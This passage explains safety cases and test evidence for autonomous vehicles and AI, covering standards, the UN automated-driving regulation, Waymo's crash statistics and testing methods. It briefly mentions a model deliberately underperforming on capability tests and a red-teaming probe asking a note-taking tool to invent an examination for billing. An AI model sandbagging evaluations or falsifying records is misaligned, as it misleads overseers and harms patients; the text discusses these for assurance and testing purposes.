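3. **Data.** The team specifies what the data must contain and how accurate the labels must be. It then collects separate sets for training, for the developers' own tests and for final verification. A requirement for enough wheelchair users belongs here, and would have exposed the gap that the reviewer found.
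4. **Learning.** The developers train the network, test it on their own test set and record the reasons for their choices, such as why they preferred one design to another.
5. **Verification.** The team checks the trained network against the requirements with data that the developers have not used. It may add mathematical analysis where that is feasible.
6. **Deployment.** Engineers install the network in the shuttle and test whether the whole vehicle still meets its safety requirements, including when the network makes errors or a camera fails.

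If the work fails at any stage, the team returns to an earlier one. Markus Borg and colleagues followed all six stages for a pedestrian emergency-braking system and published the complete case in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), though the system ran only in a simulator.

AMLAS takes the requirements of the whole system as given, so it would probably not have revealed the vans outside the library. The York group has a companion method that covers the system and its surroundings. AMLAS also assumes a network that learns from labelled examples and stops learning before deployment. A language model that many customers use for different tasks fits this description poorly.

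### UL 4600: what the case has to address

While AMLAS guides the people who build a component, UL 4600 guides those who write and assess the safety case for a whole autonomous product. The American safety organisation UL first published this standard in 2020. It helps fill a gap left by older car standards such as ISO 26262, which deals with faults in electronics and software, and ISO 21448, which deals with functions that are inadequate even when nothing is broken. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* considers these older standards insufficient for the higher levels of automation. It describes the UL 4600 case as covering the vehicle, the infrastructure and the company's processes, including its safety culture.

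UL 4600 gives long lists of topics that the writers of a safety case must address or explain leaving out, such as unusual road users, maintenance mistakes and faults in testing tools. It does not set a maximum injury rate or prescribe a particular road test. The lists make a team less likely to forget something, but they can only include what the committee thought of. The standard also requires independent assessment, as well as measurements that would reveal when a claim has become false. For example, the shuttle's operator might count how often people step out, because the exposure claim is false if this happens on more than one trip in 1,000.

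### The United Nations regulation on automated driving

UL 4600 is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. On 24 June 2026, the United Nations forum that sets international vehicle rules adopted the first global regulation for automated driving systems, and a safety case is central to it. It applies to systems that perform the entire driving task within defined operating conditions. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), this includes systems that sometimes hand control back to a driver.

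The forum adopted the rules in two legal forms. UN Regulation No. 185 binds the countries that apply it, including EU members, Japan and South Korea. These countries recognise each other's approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 also covers the United States, China and Canada, but each country decides whether and how to put it into national law. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that the vote on the binding version was unanimous.

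A manufacturer's safety case must present claims, arguments and evidence that the system is free from unreasonable risk. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), drawing on the January draft, explains that the case must define the safety objectives, identify the hazards and the measures against them, and show that the manufacturer has validated the system for its intended use. The manufacturer must describe the operating conditions in detail, including the roads, weather, lighting and other traffic. Evidence comes from simulation, test tracks and public roads, and the manufacturer must show that its simulations are credible. It must also have an audited safety management system and keep monitoring the vehicles in service. The authority reviews the case and can order further tests.

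The system must be at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver" (Gardner, 2026, *UN automated driving regulation*). The regulation gives no figure for this standard. One provision in the draft states that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision". A co-chair of the drafting group told the forum in March that the rules relied more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on pass/fail tests, according to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). The shuttle's supplier would therefore have to propose its own figure for a careful driver and defend it. Draft guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs calls for manufacturers to explain how they determine and apply this standard. That allows for differences between countries, but two authorities could accept different figures for the same vehicle.

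Regulation 185 is not yet in force. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) predicted that it would enter into force in about a month, but the treaty procedure takes longer. The United Nations (2026) received the text for notification on 28 July, and it counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of the treaty's parties object within six months of the notification. The regulation can therefore enter into force in late January 2027 at the earliest. The forum plans to adopt the guidance document, which covers the structure of safety cases, in March 2027.

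Negotiators have listed the safety case as a topic for a second phase of work, which begins in The Hague on 7 December 2026. The list also includes "end-to-end" systems, in which a single AI model does everything from perception to decision. In an October paper listed by GlobalAutoRegs, Japan pointed out that it is hard to see how such systems reach their decisions or to reproduce those decisions, and that investigators would struggle to find the cause of an accident. End-to-end systems also make a safety case harder to construct. The shuttle's argument separates detection from braking because engineers can test them separately, but an end-to-end model may have no identifiable part that detects pedestrians.

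### Safety cases for general-purpose models

The developer of a general-purpose model cannot list its uses and often does not know what it can do until after training. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that evaluators may also have no correct answers to compare with the model's outputs. If the supplier replaces the model without notice, a customer's safety case may describe a version that is no longer running.

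Most importantly, a safety case has to address misuse as well as malfunction. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four arguments that a developer might make: that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that outside controls prevent it from doing so, that it behaves well even though it could cause one, and that other credible AI systems judge it safe.

Developers find inability the easiest of these to test. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) wrote a CAE template for arguing that a model cannot give attackers dangerous help. The developer describes plausible attacks, chooses test tasks that should be easier than those attacks, and tries hard to get the model to complete them. If the model fails, the developer infers that it would also fail at real attacks. A reviewer can object that the testers gave the model poor tools, that the tasks were harder than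 the attacks in some respect, or that the model deliberately underperformed. When a newer model succeeds at the tasks, the developer can no longer make this argument and has to rely on safeguards or good behaviour, for which the evidence is usually weaker.

Because many developers face the same problems, Lee and colleagues propose reusable patterns, which are partial arguments that a team fills in for its own system. Their four patterns cover:

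- capabilities that evaluators discover only by testing
- comparison with an existing practice when no correct answer is available
- updates and redeployment
- decisions that depend on a risk threshold

One case study is a system that evaluates bids for government contracts. Nobody can prove which bid deserved to win, so a developer might compare the system with human evaluators and claim that it adds no risk. This claim is reassuring only if the human evaluators have a good record, and nobody may ever have assessed them. Safety case patterns save work and make cases easier to compare, but they make it easy to produce a plausible document about a system that the writer does not understand.

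### Paperwork, bias and the Nimrod

In September 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after mid-air refuelling, and all 14 people on board died. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had prepared a safety case for the aircraft. Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior lawyer who led an independent review, reported in 2009 that leaked fuel had most likely ignited on a hot air duct. He found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for some thirty years, and had treated the work as a paperwork exercise. They had left about 40% of the hazards unresolved, and the independent adviser, QinetiQ, had not checked the work properly. Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have revealed the danger and prevented the loss.

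The Nimrod Review recommended keeping safety cases but making them shorter and calling them "risk cases", so that writers would look for risks rather than for proof of safety. Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation, sees a similar danger in the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. It supports the safety case in the United Nations draft but warns that without independent evaluation the case could become "a documentation exercise". The Nimrod safety case was flawed even though it had an independent adviser, so the evaluator also needs the time, skill and freedom to reject the case.

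Nancy Leveson, who studies system safety at MIT, argues in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that safety cases encourage confirmation bias, because people who set out to argue that a system is safe tend to notice evidence in their favour and explain away the rest. She says engineers should therefore try to show that the system is unsafe. She also objects that most writing on safety cases explains how to prepare them or gives opinions about them, without testing whether they work.

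Evidence for the benefits of safety cases is still thin. For a 2017 NASA report, Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill surveyed more than 50 sources, interviewed practitioners and sorted the claimed benefits into seven groups. Most of the support came from experience and case studies, not from comparisons of similar projects with and without a safety case. Such comparisons are difficult because serious accidents are rare, and countries that introduce safety cases usually change other things too. After Piper Alpha, for example, Britain also moved offshore safety to a different regulator. Civil aviation achieved its safety record mainly through detailed certification rules, so safety cases are evidently not necessary in every industry.

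Defenders of safety cases can reply that aviation's rules are based on decades of experience with similar aircraft, and that nobody has comparable experience with driverless shuttles or AI agents. Somebody still has to explain why the available tests are sufficient, and writing the explanation down at least allows others to challenge it. This is a good reason to require an explicit argument where no proven rules exist, but it does not show that requiring one reduces accidents.

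### Assurance 2.0

Bloomfield and Rushby designed Assurance 2.0 partly to counter confirmation bias. The writers of a safety case must record defeaters in it, along with the answer to each, and should accept a claim only when they can find no remaining doubt that would change the decision. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) applies the method to cars. In the shuttle's case, the wheelchair users and the vans would stay on record as defeaters, so that anyone who later wanted to remove the low sensor would see why it was there.

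Assurance 2.0 also asks how well evidence distinguishes a true claim from a false one. Philosophers call the measures for this confirmation measures, and a simple one compares two probabilities:

P(evidence if the claim is true) / P(evidence if the claim is false).

Suppose a good pedestrian detector passes a test with people in bright clothing 99% of the time, and a bad detector passes 90% of the time. The ratio is 1.1, so a reviewer who began with even odds that the detector is good should be only 52% confident after a pass. If a good detector passes a test in low sun 95% of the time and a bad one 10%, the ratio is 9.5 and a pass raises confidence to about 90%. The developer may prefer the bright-clothing test because its product is more likely to pass, but passing it is much weaker evidence that the detector is good.

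These measures weaken Leveson's objection without removing it. If the people who want approval also write the defeaters, they may choose ones they can answer. Independent reviewers can add others, but the safety case will still omit any that nobody has thought of. *Assessing a Safety Case* (2026) offers reviewers guidance for judging the support for each claim separately.

### Can confidence in an argument be a number?

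One way to estimate how confident decision makers should be in the top claim is to assign a probability to each piece of the argument and combine them. Suppose a case has 20 sub-claims, all of them necessary, and experts are 95% confident in each. If the doubts are independent, confidence in the top claim is 0.95 to the power of 20, or about 36%. If all the doubts have the same cause, such as a faulty simulator, confidence could be 95%. In the worst case, where no two sub-claims fail together, the doubts add up to 100% and the top claim is certainly false. All three calculations use the same expert judgements, and few people know enough about how the doubts are related to choose between them.

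More elaborate methods have similar problems. Graydon and Holloway (2017) examined twelve proposed techniques for quantifying confidence in assurance arguments and found cases in which each gave implausible results. The initial probabilities are also often guesses, and an executive who sees only a precise final figure may not realize this. Bloomfield and Rushby use probabilities, but they want reviewers to judge first whether the argument is logically sound, because a high probability doesn't make up for a missing step.

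In *Assessing Confidence in Frontier AI Safety Cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) tried the approach on an argument that a general-purpose model could not help with cyberattacks. They found confidence hard to quantify, but trying to do so helped improve the argument. They also proposed having several language models estimate the probabilities and revise them in rounds, as panels of experts do. This makes the estimates easier to reproduce, but models with similar training may make the same mistakes.

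Refusing to use numbers also has a drawback, because even a small doubt about the argument can matter more than the risk calculated in it. Suppose the operator is 99.9% confident in the shuttle's case. The injury rate is one in ten million trips if the case is right and one in 10,000 if it is wrong. The 0.1% of doubt adds 1/1,000 × 1/10,000, or another one in ten million, which doubles the expected rate. With 99% confidence, the expected rate would be about eleven times the figure in the case.

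## How much test evidence is enough

The shuttle's safety case relied on a statistical rule that 30,000 recorded crossings without a miss support an upper limit of one miss in 10,000 crossings. The short calculation behind this rule also shows why some safety claims need only days of testing and others would need centuries.

### The limit after a run without failures

Suppose a system has the same probability p of failing on every trial, and the trials are independent, so that the result of one does not change the chances on the next. The system passes a single trial with probability 1 − p, and n trials in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. A tester who has seen n passes wants to know how high p could be before such a run would be surprising. If "surprising" means a chance of 5%, the limit is the value of p that solves

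(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

After 3,000 trials without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate, at 95% confidence, is one in 1,000. This means that a system with a higher failure rate would have had less than a 5% chance of passing every trial. It does not mean that the true rate has a 95% probability of being below the limit, because that probability also depends on what the tester had reason to believe before the trials.

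If one trial fails, the tester has to find the p for which no failures or one failure would be surprising:

(1 − p)^n + np(1 − p)^(n−1) = 0.05.

With one failure in n trials, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is about 4.7/n, so the limit after 3,000 trials rises to one in 630. To support a limit of one in 1,000 despite the failure, the developer needs about 4,740 trials and should fix that number in advance. If the developer instead plans 3,000 trials and adds 1,740 more only if exactly one fails, a system that really fails once in 1,000 trials would pass 7.6% of the time instead of 5%, because it could pass with either no failures in the first 3,000 trials or one failure there and none in the next 1,740.

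The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble real use, that the tester notices every failure, and that the system stays the same. Suppose the shuttle passes 3,000 trials on dry days, but 10% of its real trips take place in rain. It could fail on every rainy trip, so the overall failure rate could be as high as 10%, however many dry trials the developer adds.

### How many miles for a comparison with human drivers?

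Kalra and Paddock applied this calculation to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. In 2013, road crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. To show that they are no worse, driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles (three divided by that rate) without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

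That is the minimum, because it assumes a perfect record. Showing that the cars are safer than human drivers takes much longer, because the tester has to distinguish between two small rates. If the cars killed 20% fewer people than human drivers, testers would need 5 billion miles for an even chance of demonstrating it, and about 43 people would die during the test. An 80% chance would take 11 billion miles. The table gives the miles needed at 95% confidence.

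| What the cars have to show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rate per 100 million miles | 1.09 | 77 | 190 |
| No worse than humans, given a perfect record | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Their own rate to within 20%, if it equals the human one | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| 20% better than humans, with an 80% chance of success | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

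Even these figures are optimistic, because Kalra and Paddock treat the human rate as known and fixed, but many injuries go unreported, and the death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. They conclude that developers cannot demonstrate safety before release by test driving alone, at least for deaths and injuries.

### What Waymo's record shows

Ten years later, Waymo has driven almost exactly the RAND distance, although only after release. It reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. Its cars were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. That is 82% fewer, or roughly 180 crashes instead of 1,020. Crashes that seriously injured or killed someone were down 95%, with three instead of 58. With three failures, the 3 in the formula becomes 7.75, so the upper limit on Waymo's rate of serious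 crashes is about a seventh of the human rate. Chance alone would be very unlikely to produce differences this large.

Waymo built the human benchmark from police crash records and estimates of the distance people drive in the counties where it operates. It included only passenger vehicles on the kinds of road its cars use, excluded freeways, and gave more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. The benchmark counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes, which is the right measure for a fleet that mostly collides with other people's cars. If two people each drive 100 miles and then collide, there is one crash per 200 miles driven but one crashed vehicle per 100 miles.

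Finally, Waymo adjusted the human injury rate upward because an estimated 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police. This is the most questionable step, since the estimate is national and may not fit these cities. Without it, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%, and Waymo made no such adjustment for serious injuries. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues published the method in a peer-reviewed paper, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (2025), when the fleet had driven 56.7 million miles.

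Critics can raise several other objections:

- Waymo's cars sometimes drive empty, and nobody can get hurt in an empty car. Waymo replies that crashes in which an airbag inflated also fell by 82%, and airbags inflate whether or not anyone is on board.
- The benchmark does not adjust for the time of day, although human crash rates are higher late at night.
- Waymo classifies an injury as serious from the police report. Where it could not obtain one, it marks the case as unknown, so the count of three may be too low.
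- The record combines many software versions, and it does not cover the freeways from which California has since barred the cars.

A benchmark that covers all drivers and cars cannot show that Waymo meets the stricter standard of a careful and competent driver. Nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive, so nobody can calculate their crash rate directly. Some studies use narrower comparisons. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles. Even compared with the newest human-driven cars, Waymo had 86% fewer claims for property damage and 90% fewer for injuries. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) used ride-hailing drivers in San Francisco as its benchmark. Waymo's crash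 rate was lower than theirs, but its competitor Cruise had a much higher rate, so one company's record is not evidence that another's cars are safe.

Most of these sources rely on Waymo's mileage figures. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) avoids them by comparing the mix of crash types. It cannot measure crash rates, but its results are consistent with Waymo's finding that the largest reduction is in collisions at intersections.

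Waymo's record is much weaker evidence about deaths. At the 2013 national rate, human drivers would cause about three deaths in 271 million miles, with about a 1 in 19 chance of causing none. Even a record with no deaths would fall just short of showing, at 95% confidence, that Waymo is no worse than human drivers. A single death would raise the upper limit on its death rate to 1.7 per 100 million miles. The national rate is a poor benchmark for city streets because it includes freeways and country roads. Waymo says that it has not driven far enough for a statistical result on deaths and does not report them separately.

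### Why nobody can test for very high reliability

Some systems have to be far more reliable than a car. Aviation rules for critical equipment call for less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, and Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, argued that no one can show this for complex software before people use it. Their reasoning goes as follows:

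1. The requirement is reasonable. Even at one failure per billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of such a failure in 30 years.
2. A run without failures supports only a prediction of similar length. An observer with no other knowledge who has watched a system work for t hours should give it a chance of t/(t + s) of working for another s hours. For an even chance of a billion more hours, the test has to last a billion hours.
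3. Nobody can test for that long. For a system that fails once in ten billion hours, the expected wait for the first failure is over a million years with one copy on test and 114 years with 10,000 copies.
4. No other evidence available before use is strong enough to fill the gap.

Engineers might therefore build such a system, but they could not know they had succeeded until long after people had begun to depend on it.

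The claim about other evidence is the easiest to dispute, and both papers defend it at length. One candidate for such evidence is a good development process. If a process has succeeded in all of n earlier projects, an observer with no prior opinion should expect it to succeed next time with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes in ten projects therefore justify only about 92% confidence that the next will succeed.

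The trend in failures as developers find and fix faults is another possible source of evidence. Butler and Finelli extrapolated this trend for six experimental programs. Even if the trend continued perfectly, finding the last fault that had to be removed would take 45,000 to 680,000 years of testing, depending on the program.

Redundancy can make a system more reliable, but less so if the redundant programs share mistakes, which testing may not reveal. Suppose three teams write separate programs, each of which fails once in 10,000 hours, and the system follows the majority. If the programs fail independently, two of them fail together about three times in 100 million hours. But a year of testing would probably not reveal a shared mistake that makes them fail together once in 100,000 hours. In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 separately written versions of a program failed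 on the same inputs much more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

The argument is convincing for requirements as strict as aviation's, but it does not set one numerical limit for all software. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) reject the common belief that they proposed such a limit, and say that the limit depends on the system and the available evidence. Designers can also require less reliability from the software. Under the British nuclear guidance that the 1993 paper describes, a safety analysis could not assume that software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands, so plants also needed separate protection. About 30,000 realistic test demands without a failure can support a claim of one failure in 10,000 demands.

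The campus shuttle's claim of less than one injury in ten million trips is harder to support because it requires 30 million trips without an injury, which would take 82 years at 1,000 trips a day. The operator therefore needs evidence beyond its own trips.

### Using evidence from before the test

Bayesian inference lets an assessor start with a probability based on earlier evidence, called a prior, and revise it as test results arrive. Littlewood and Strigini show how easily the prior can determine the conclusion. In one of their examples, an assessor concludes after 1,000 hours without a failure that a system has an even chance of running for a million more. To reach that conclusion, the assessor must have given it a 46% chance before the test began. Assessors also seldom have grounds for assigning a probability to every possible failure rate, so a probability curve chosen for convenience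 adds unjustified assumptions.

Conservative Bayesian inference asks for less. The assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports, and the method finds the least favourable prior consistent with them. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, applied it to driverless cars whose developer aims for a hundredth of the human death rate. Suppose the assessor is 90% confident that the developer has succeeded. In the worst case, the car then has a 90% chance of only just meeting the goal and a 10% chance of being slightly worse than a human driver. The odds that it is a good car start at 9 to 1, and 95% confidence requires 19 to 1. Driving n miles without a death multiplies the odds by about

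e^(n × 1.09/100,000,000),

because a bad car would be more likely to have killed someone by then. The odds reach 19 to 1 after 69 million miles, a quarter of the RAND distance. With only 10% confidence at the start, the car needs 476 million miles.

A death makes the method require many more miles than its rivals. After one death, it needs 3.9 billion miles to support a limit of 0.41 deaths per 100 million miles, while standard priors need about 1 billion. This is because the method's worst case allows that a good car may be almost perfect, in which case a death would be strong evidence that the car is bad.

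The saving therefore depends on whether the 90% is justified. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the 90% could come from a simple, conventional subsystem that stops the car and that engineers can verify thoroughly. However, an assessor who trusts the subsystem has to allow for hazards its designers overlooked, like the vans that hid pedestrians from the shuttle.

The method still assumes that the test trips resemble the real ones. It also usually assumes that the test trips are independent of each other. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, warn that small departures from independence can change the result considerably. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) extends the method to tests with correlated results. Salako and Muhammad add that a prior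 is conservative only for a particular claim. For example, the worst prior for "the failure rate is below the limit" may be too favourable for "the next 1,000 trips will go without a failure".

A software update weakens the evidence even if the developer expects an improvement. Suppose version A has driven its 69 million miles without a death, and the assessor is 99% confident that version B is no worse. Zhao and colleagues calculate that B needs another 19 million miles. At 80% confidence, B needs 170 million, more than A did, because the assessor's strong belief about the design goal applied only to A. The same calculation applies when an unchanged car moves to a new city. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) likewise calls for some road testing of every version.

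### Counting smaller accidents and near misses

Minor collisions happen much more often than deaths, so a tester can measure their rate sooner. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) describes 6.1 million miles as enough to detect moderate to large differences in low-severity events. In *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle Reliability?*, an exchange on an engineers' mailing list, Bishop (2016) proposed counting crashes rather than deaths, since seat belts and airbags will still stop most crashes from becoming fatal. About a million miles would then be enough. Thomas (2016) replied that this holds only if the cars meet the same range and frequency of conditions as human drivers.

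The method also assumes that the same share of crashes is fatal for machines as for people. Waymo's figures show that such shares can change. Among human drivers, about one injury crash in 18 is serious, but for Waymo it is about one in 60. Someone who applied the human share to Waymo's injury crashes would have predicted ten serious ones, but there were three. That error would have made Waymo look more dangerous than it was, but the same assumption could make another car look safer than it is. If a car had 80% fewer crashes than human drivers but each was five times as likely to be fatal, it would have just as many fatal crashes.

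Near misses are even more common, but they are less closely linked to deaths, because a car that drives cautiously may brake hard very often. Zhao and colleagues also reject safety claims based on how often test drivers take over from the software. The trend in takeovers helps developers plan their work, but it does not measure accidents. A software update can also break the link between small events and serious ones, for example if it prevents scrapes in car parks but makes the car slower to detect people at night.

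### Simulating faster than real time

Simulation seems to remove the shortage of miles. By 2020, Waymo had simulated more than 10 billion miles and driven about 20 million on roads, according to Zhao and colleagues. Ten billion independent miles without a death would support an upper limit of 0.03 deaths per 100 million miles, far below the human rate.

Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 2011 that faster computers had made very long tests feasible, but that the main doubts were now about the test equipment and the program that checks each result. For example, running a traffic simulator for longer does not show how a car handles construction zones with unusual markings if the simulator contains none. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and replaced the drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated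 it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence about crashes that people cause, but it cannot reveal new kinds of crash that only a machine would cause.

Developers can at least repeat a simulation for every new version. But if they fix each failure and run the same scenarios again, they gradually fit the software to those scenarios. A perfect score is then much weaker evidence of how the software will perform in real traffic.

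### Releasing the system in stages

An operator can also start with a small service and collect evidence as it grows. Suppose the operator expands only while nobody has been injured, and each stage has as many trips as all the earlier stages combined. After n trips without an injury, the 95% upper limit on the injury rate is about 3/n. If the true rate were at that limit, the next n trips would injure three people on average. Each stage therefore doubles the evidence while keeping the possible harm small. A town with 20 million trips a year could collect the required 30 million within a few years, but a single campus could not.

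Staged release does not prove that the system is safe before people use it. Littlewood and Strigini describe it as setting a less strict requirement at first, which makes it an open decision about acceptable risk. The first passengers and the pedestrians around them bear that risk, and the pedestrians have usually not agreed to it.

The limit of 3/n also does not apply when the next stage differs from the earlier ones. A shuttle that has completed a million trips on campus has no record on the road beside the school. If the developer updates the software every month, the count should, strictly speaking, restart each time, and no version will complete 30 million trips.

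Waymo says it checks every release against its own acceptance criteria, and that the combined record shows those checks work. This makes the record evidence about the checking process. Under Littlewood and Strigini's formula, 20 safe releases in a row would give the next one a 95% chance of being safe. The remaining 5% chance that it is unsafe gives an operator good reason to try each new version on a small part of the fleet first.

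## Methods for testing learned systems

Statistics on test results are useful only after testers have chosen the trials and decided what counts as a failure. A learned system has no full specification to guide these choices, so testers need other ways to select inputs and judge outputs.

Suppose a hospital wants to buy a tool that records and transcribes consultations, then uses a language model to draft a note for the patient's record. The doctor corrects and signs the draft. The hospital can test the tool even though nobody can write down the right note for every possible conversation in advance.

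### Held-out data

Held-out data are examples that the developers have not used for training. The hospital could collect 2,000 recorded consultations, have experienced doctors write the notes, keep the recordings and notes from the supplier, and compare the tool's drafts with the doctors' notes. The result applies to similar consultations, so if most of the recordings come from the heart clinic, they provide little evidence about the children's ward.

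The supplier also has to keep related examples together when it splits its own data into training and test sets. If it trains the tool on one visit by a patient and tests it on another visit by the same patient, the tool may get the patient's medicines right only because they appeared in its training data.

Even careful held-out tests can overestimate accuracy. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht and colleagues (2019) built a new test set for ImageNet, a well-known collection of labelled photographs, following the original procedure as closely as possible. The accuracy of existing image classifiers fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, apparently because the new photographs were slightly harder. Repeated use also makes a test set less informative. If 20 equally good versions of the tool each get 90% of notes right on average, and their errors are unrelated, the best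 of them will score about 91.3% on 2,000 consultations by luck alone.

### Scenarios and simulation

Held-out data contain few examples of rare situations. In scenario-based testing, people who know the work describe situations that could lead to harm and then vary the details. For example, a daughter interprets for her father during a medical visit, and the doctor changes the dose of a medicine halfway through the visit. Testers could vary the number of speakers, background noise, accents, length of the visit, number of medicines and when the dose changes.

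With five values for each of these six features, there are 15,625 combinations, but a well-chosen set of 25 includes every pair of values. Richard Kuhn and colleagues at the US standards agency NIST found that one or two conditions were enough to trigger most faults in the programs they studied, which is why testing such a set works for much ordinary software. There is less reason to rely on it for a neural network, whose output can depend on many small details at once.

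Simulation makes it easy to run many scenarios. To test a tool that writes notes from hospital consultations, a separate language model could play the patient from a sheet of facts, with a speech program reading its lines aloud. Because the testers wrote the sheet, they know what the note should contain. But simulated patients may speak in complete sentences and never mumble, so the tool may make fewer errors than it would with real patients. The hospital can check this by recreating 100 real consultations in the simulator and seeing whether the tool makes the same mistakes as it did in the originals. Simulation is more reliable for finding failures than for estimating how often they happen, because testers can confirm a suspected failure by repeating the case with an actor.

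### Metamorphic tests

In a metamorphic test, the tester makes a known change to the input that should either change the output in a known way or leave it the same. T. Y. Chen and colleagues proposed the method in 1998 for programs whose correct output is hard to determine. If the hospital's testers edit a recording so that the doctor prescribes 10 milligrams rather than 5, the dose in the note should change and the rest should stay the same. If they add the noise of a trolley in the corridor, the content of the note should not change. If the patient's allergy then disappears from the note, the testers have found a fault without having to write a model answer.

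Zhou and Sun (2019), in *Metamorphic Testing of Driverless Cars*, applied the method to Baidu's Apollo software, which detects obstacles from laser reflections. They added random points to the laser data outside the area where the car could drive. These points should not have hidden any obstacle inside that area, but the software detected fewer obstacles in 27 of 1,000 tests when they added ten points, and in 335 when they added 1,000. They did not need to know where the real obstacles were.

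A system that is consistently wrong can still pass. For example, a tool that never records allergies will omit them with or without corridor noise. The expected relation may also be false. Changing a patient's sex should change some notes but not others, so doctors need to review the list of relations.

### Coverage

Coverage measures how much of a system a set of tests has exercised. For ordinary code, it is often the share of lines that ran during the tests. Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, generated 31,000 sets of tests for five large Java programs. Larger sets covered more code and found more faults, but among sets of the same size, the correlation between coverage and faults found was low to moderate.

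Researchers adapted code coverage to neural networks as "neuron coverage", the share of a network's units that at least one test activates. Harel-Canada and colleagues (2020) found that tests designed to increase neuron coverage detected fewer defects and looked less natural. Unlike a line of code, a unit has no fixed function, so activating it once is weak evidence that it works.

Coverage of situations is easier to interpret. A hospital with eight clinics whose patients speak five first languages can draw a table with 40 cells, one for each combination of clinic and language, and count the test consultations in each. An empty cell shows a combination that nobody has tested. However, a full table does not show that the tool works, because a single easy consultation can fill a cell.

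### Red teaming

Red teamers try to make a system fail, using the result of each attempt to choose the next. To find accidental failures in the note-taking tool, a tester might play a doctor who considers cancer aloud and then rules it out, and check whether the tool records it as a diagnosis. To look for harmful behaviour, the tester might ask the tool to add a physical examination that never happened so that the hospital can charge for it.

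A report on red teaming should state how many attempts the testers made and what they knew about medicine and the tool. If the tool agrees to falsify a note once in 1,000 requests, a tester who asks 20 times has a 2% chance of seeing it. Fixing the exact wording that succeeded also achieves little unless the testers then try related requests. (Defending the tool against outside attackers requires further methods.)

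### Benchmarks and construct validity

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets people compare systems. The supplier of the note-taking tool might advertise that its language model correctly answers 95% of the questions in a medical licensing exam. The hospital should ask whether this score is evidence that the tool writes good notes, because an exam question provides the relevant facts in writing, while the tool has to work out who said what and include everything important.

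Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what people claim it measures. Psychologists developed the idea for qualities that nobody can observe directly, such as personality. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. About 78% of the papers defined the quality they set out to measure, but almost half of those definitions, such as that of "harmlessness", were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 16% of the papers gave uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results, and only 53% offered evidence that the benchmark was valid.

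More than a quarter of the benchmarks included items partly because they were easy to obtain, which can bias a test in ways that are hard to notice. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that students take without calculators. Its writers choose numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so success on AIME doesn't predict how a model will handle larger numbers.

The review also examines GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems. Its developers wrote the problems from scratch and gave their model a calculator so that arithmetic slips would not affect the score. The reviewers consider the benchmark a valid test of school mathematics but a less satisfactory measure of "logical reasoning", because the problems also require reading comprehension and nobody has measured the two skills separately.

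These findings describe how researchers design and report benchmarks, but do not show how well each score predicts performance in use. When two experts read the same paper, they agreed only moderately. The review excludes benchmarks that companies published outside conferences, so it may not cover the tests that customers see most often.

### Contamination and automated graders

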